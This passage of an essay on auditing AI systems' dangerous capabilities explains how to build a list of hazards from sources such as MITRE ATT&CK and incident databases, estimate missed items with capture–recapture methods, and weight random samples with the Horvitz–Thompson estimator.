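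Potts and colleagues advise teams to record such items and regularly review whether the scope should change. Such a file might have included cryptanalysis, since it lies between mathematics and hacking.

### Where the items come from

No single source is good enough, but different sources have different gaps.

| Source | What it offers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Detailed steps in cyberattacks | Methods that no attacker has used yet |
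| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risks from many published frameworks | Risks in non-English or specialist literature |
| Incident databases | Harms that have happened | Harms that journalists didn't report |
| Open expert elicitation | Dangers that nobody has written down | Dangers outside the experts' fields |
| Developers' and regulators' lists | Dangers already under watch | Everything else |

ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the US nonprofit MITRE, is nearly a finished sampling frame for cyberattacks. It lists attackers' aims as "tactics" and the ways of achieving them as "techniques". The October release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for ordinary corporate networks, plus separate lists for phones and industrial equipment.

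The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader but needs more work. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,725 entries from 74 documents. The frameworks covered an average of only eight of its 24 types of risk, with a range of one to 20, so starting from a single framework would probably miss most of the types. The repository excludes frameworks about a single sector and documents in languages other than English, and it doesn't rate how likely or severe a risk is.

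The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks rather than capabilities, so someone has to work out what an AI system would need to do to bring each one about. Many entries also overlap. Its *Repository Update* (2025) shows growth from about 770 entries in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025, but much of that may be the same dangers under new names.

Incident databases can reveal dangers that theorists overlooked, but their counts depend heavily on where people look. The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm from AI. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes targeted searches of news sources in Southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new entries, including a concentrated group from Kosovo. Because the searches targeted that region, the group does not show that AI had become more dangerous in Kosovo.

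Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and people submit only some of those. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) finds that media attention also shifts between types of harm. One incident is therefore enough reason to list an item, but the number of incidents is a poor guide to the item's importance.

Experts can fill some of the remaining gaps if they are asked an open-ended question. An organizer could ask cryptographers, fraud investigators and hospital engineers how someone with a tireless, skilled assistant could do serious damage in their field. They shouldn't see the existing lists first, because they would probably repeat them. This doesn't have to take long, since one of the hospital groups found 61 risks in two hours.

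The compilers then merge duplicates and record which sources named each item. They should keep items that look far too easy or far too hard for today's AI, because removing them would repeat the selection that shapes ordinary benchmarks.

### Estimating what is missing

If two groups list dangerous capabilities independently, the overlap between their lists gives an estimate of how many both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark and release the animals they catch, then see how many animals in a second catch carry a mark.

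Suppose group A lists 60 dangerous capabilities, group B lists 50, and 30 are on both lists. Group B found half of A's items (30 of 60). If it also found half of all the items that exist, its 50 items are half of the total:

total ≈ 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different items, so about 20 are on neither.

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) used the overlap between the hazard lists of two contractors competing for a British defence project to estimate how many hazards both had missed. Midway through, the contractors had listed 46 and 40 hazards, with 22 in common, which implies about 84 in total and 20 that both had missed. At the end they had 40 and 41, with 35 in common, which implies about 47 in total and one that both had missed. The lists probably improved, but the project had also dropped some optional features,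 and a different auditor did the second comparison.

Deciding whether two items match can be difficult. One contractor wrote "human error", while the other listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals. In the example with 60 and 50 items, finding 25 matches instead of 30 would raise the estimated number of missing items from 20 to 35, and finding 40 would lower it to 5.

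Groups that think alike cause a worse problem. Suppose there are 100 capabilities, 50 obvious and 50 obscure. Each of two groups has a 90% chance of listing each obvious one and a 10% chance of listing each obscure one.

| | Exist | Each group lists | Both list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 50 | 45 | 40.5 |
| Obscure | 50 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 41 |

The formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61. The groups have found 59 different items between them, so they would conclude that two are missing, when 41 are. The obvious items inflate the overlap, which makes both lists look nearly complete. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same effect in health records, where some people are more likely than others to appear on any list.

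The error again depends on a covariance. If p₁ and p₂ are an item's chances of appearing on the two lists and N is the true total,

estimate ≈ N / (1 + Cov(p₁, p₂) / (mean(p₁) × mean(p₂)))

AI safety researchers read many of the same papers, so two groups' chances of listing each item would probably have a large positive covariance. Items that no group could think of don't affect the overlap. In the hospital study, the method put the total at about 190 risks, of which the groups had found about 110. That estimate was probably too low for the service as a whole, because the diagram had steered both groups away from problems outside its boundary.

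More groups help, especially groups from different fields. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because with only two you can't tell whether they depend on each other. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) found substantial underestimates with fewer than four inspectors.

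With several groups, one can use a formula that allows some items to be harder to find. Researchers used a version of it for whooping cough, where doctors often miss mild cases (*Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*). If t groups produce f₁ items that only one group lists and f₂ items that exactly two list, then

missing ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

If four groups each make a list, and 40 items appear on only one list and 20 on exactly two, then at least 30 more are probably missing from all four. This minimum can be wrong if the groups copy from each other.

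### Drawing the sample

The auditors should set the list, the thresholds and each item's inclusion probability before they look at how well AI performs. They then pick the items at random, ideally with random numbers that outsiders can check, such as the result of a public lottery on a date announced in advance.

An auditor can give severe items a much higher chance of being sampled, as long as every item has a known, nonzero chance. Severity ratings will be unreliable. Caseley and colleagues found that the contractors gave the same severity rating to only 23 of the 35 hazards they shared, and in two cases one contractor rated a hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. A wrong rating gives an item an unsuitable chance of being sampled, which makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

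Kawano and colleagues show what happens when an analysis ignores unequal chances of selection. They used a dataset of conversations with AI in which people had rated every response, so the true average was known. They drew samples in which responses users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed them as if every response had been equally likely. The correlation between selection and rating was tiny, about 0.03 at one sample size. But the error didn't shrink as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

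Auditors will sometimes draw an item they can't test. They should report it as untested rather than swap it for a more convenient one, because swapping would again favour measurable capabilities. An item with a 5% chance of selection represents 20 items on the list, so leaving three such items untested puts up to 60 in doubt.

### From 38 tests to 400 capabilities

Suppose the list has 400 items, 40 of them severe. The auditors test 20 of the severe items and 18 of the other 360, and count how many cross their threshold within a year.

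| | On the list | Tested | Inclusion probability | Crossed | Items each test stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Other | 360 | 18 | 0.05 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 400 | 38 | | 7 | | 32 |

Without weights, 7 of 38 items crossed, or 18%. But severe items make up more than half of the tests and only a tenth of the list, and in this example they cross more often. Weighting each result by the number of items it stands for gives

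6 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.05 = 12 + 20 = 32

That is 32 of 400, or 8%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson. *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026) gives the general form:

estimated total = Σ (y_i / π_i)

The sum runs over the tested items, π_i is an item's inclusion probability, and y_i is its result, which here is 1 if it crossed and 0 if it didn't. The method works because an item contributes y_i / π_i with probability π_i and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution over possible draws is therefore π_i × (y_i / π_i) = y_i, which is what it would contribute if the auditors tested everything.

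The estimate of 32 is right on average, but any one draw may be far off. For each group of N items with n tested, of which a share p crossed, the variance of the estimated total is approximately

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

This gives a variance of about 9 for the severe items and 380 for the others. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 20 items. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the less severe group, where one more crossing would have raised the estimate by 20. One crossing in 18 tests is compatible with one to about 95 crossings among the 360 less severe items.

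The estimate for the severe items is much more precise, at 12 of 40 with a standard error of 3. An auditor should report the two groups separately, because the overall figure of 8% is too uncertain for most decisions and doesn't show that nearly a third of the severe items crossed.

### Keeping the list and the tests current

To measure progress, auditors should test many of the same items every year. Some items are much easier for AI than others, so changing the items can change the score even when capabilities haven't changed. If an item's results in successive years have a correlation of 0.8, an auditor who drew new items each year would need five times as many tests to measure the yearly change as precisely as one who reused the same items.

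If the panel never changes, developers may train on its tests, and it will never include new dangers. Auditors could replace a quarter of the items each year with new random draws. If scores on the old items then rise faster than scores on comparable new ones, developers may have trained on the old tests. The auditors should also run last year's model on the new items, so that they don't mistake a change of items for progress.

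Capabilities with flat results should still be tracked, because dropping them would leave mainly those that improve. An item on which AI has failed for five years should keep its place unless a random draw replaces it. MITRE's catalogue is a good model for retiring items from the list itself. Each release comes with a detailed record of changes, and the October release restored a phone technique that had last appeared in version 11.

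Each test should range from tasks that current AI can do to tasks that even the best specialists find hard, so that it doesn't saturate as METR's time horizon did. Auditors should add harder tasks well before the best models reach the top, then test the same models on both the old and the new tasks to connect the two scales.

Auditors should also publish what they didn't measure. For each part of the list, readers need to know how many items the auditors tested, how many they didn't draw, and how many they drew but couldn't test. The rows of zeros that Prandi and colleagues published for loss of control are more useful than an average score, because they show where the average gives no information.

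### Objections

The most basic objection is that capabilities have no natural units. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). Such a split adds items without changing what attackers can do, and it can change the results. Suppose 20 of 100 cyber items and 12 of 300 other items cross a threshold, which is 8% overall. Splitting every cyber item into three that behave alike raises the overall share to 12% (72 of 600).

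Setting each field's weight separately solves part of this. If cyberattacks always count for a quarter of the total, the result is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8% before and after the split. Keeping the same units from year to year also makes the trend more reliable than the level. But someone still has to choose the weights and decide what a single step is, so "8% of dangerous capabilities" always means 8% of a particular list.

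Unforeseen capabilities are harder to deal with, because a random sample can represent only what is on the list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing tests fail to capture risks from AI in new domains and on novel tasks. Auditors can at least measure how often the list misses a dangerous capability. Each year they could collect newly discovered dangerous capabilities and count how many were on the previous year's list. If 12 of 15 were, the list covered 80% of them.

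Safety engineers have used a similar measure. Caseley and colleagues cite research in which a standard method of finding industrial hazards had identified 71% of those that later appeared in accident reports. The measure is available too late to prevent the first surprise, and it counts only dangers that somebody noticed, so developers still need people who explore models freely and look for things that aren't on any list.

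Another objection is that severe risks are rare, so a random sample wastes most of its tests on unimportant items. This is a good objection to giving every item the same chance of selection. If the auditors had done that with their 38 tests, they would have tested only about four of the 40 severe items. The standard error would have been about 16 instead of 20 for all 400 items, but about 9 instead of 3 for the severe items.

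The better design depends on what the auditors want to know. If a severe crossing matters ten times as much as any other crossing, the total harm in the example is 10 × 12 + 20 = 140 points. The standard error is about 36 points with the unequal design and 89 with the even one.

Cost is also a serious limit. Kawano and colleagues cite a cost of $9,337 to run a single model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, and laboratory trials with people cost far more. Auditors can give expensive tests a lower chance of being selected, as long as it isn't zero. A standard result in survey statistics is that a test should have half the chance of selection if it costs four times as much as another that is otherwise alike.

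They can also use forecasts to get more out of each test. Suppose experts estimate each item's chance of crossing, and their estimates for all 400 items add up to 50. For the 20 severe items tested the estimates add up to 8, and for the 18 others to 2, while 6 and 1 actually crossed. The auditors correct the forecast by its weighted errors:

50 + (6 − 8) / 0.5 + (1 − 2) / 0.05 = 50 − 4 − 20 = 26

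Kawano and colleagues call this prediction-powered inference. It removes systematic errors in the forecasts and is more precise than the simple estimate if the forecasts are fairly good. AI models could supply the forecasts cheaply. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), language models' estimates of probabilities in a ransomware attack were within 6% of human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the experts', so the correction is still necessary.

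A public list might also help attackers. For cyberattacks the added risk is probably small, since ATT&CK is already public and defenders rely on it. In biology, a list of the difficult steps could help an attacker, and news that AI now helps with a particular step could help even more. An independent body could keep the biology part of the list secret and publish only totals and the selection rules. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the file. Inspectors could later use it to confirm that nobody had removed items after seeing the results.

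Auditors can also replace a dangerous task with a harmless one that needs similar skills. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests first checking that results on the substitute predict results on other, similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation. That is a low bar, because up to three quarters of the variation could remain unexplained. Keeping the list of tasks secret also has a drawback, because outsiders can't point out what is missing, but secrecy is probably still justified for biological weapons.

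### A watch list and a random audit

A watch list and a random sample fit easily into one design, because a capability on the watch list simply has an inclusion probability of 1. Suppose a developer watches the 20 capabilities it considers most dangerous and also draws 38 of the other 380 by lot, giving each a chance of 0.1. If 9 of the watched items and 2 of the audited ones cross a threshold, the estimate is

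9 / 1 + 2 / 0.1 = 29

That is about 7% of the 400, with a standard error of 13 items. The watch list alone would have suggested 45%.

In a given year, the audit would probably miss any one danger. If cryptanalysis had been among the 380, the audit would have had only a 10% chance of including it. But if 20 capabilities outside the watch list had crossed their thresholds, the chance of finding at least one would be about 88%. The audit is therefore good for showing that a watch list misses many dangers, while the watch list is better for following known dangers. When an audited item crosses its threshold, the developer can add it to the watch list and look closely at related items.

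If none of the 38 audited items had crossed, it would be unlikely that more than about 28 of the 380 had. That limit is weak reassurance if even one crossing could cause a catastrophe, but a watch list alone gives no such limit.

The audit can begin with rough tests, and cyberattacks are the obvious place to start because a list of techniques already exists. A developer could randomly draw 23 of the 227 techniques ATT&CK lists for corporate networks, giving each about a 0.1 chance of selection, before anyone agrees on a list for the other dangers.
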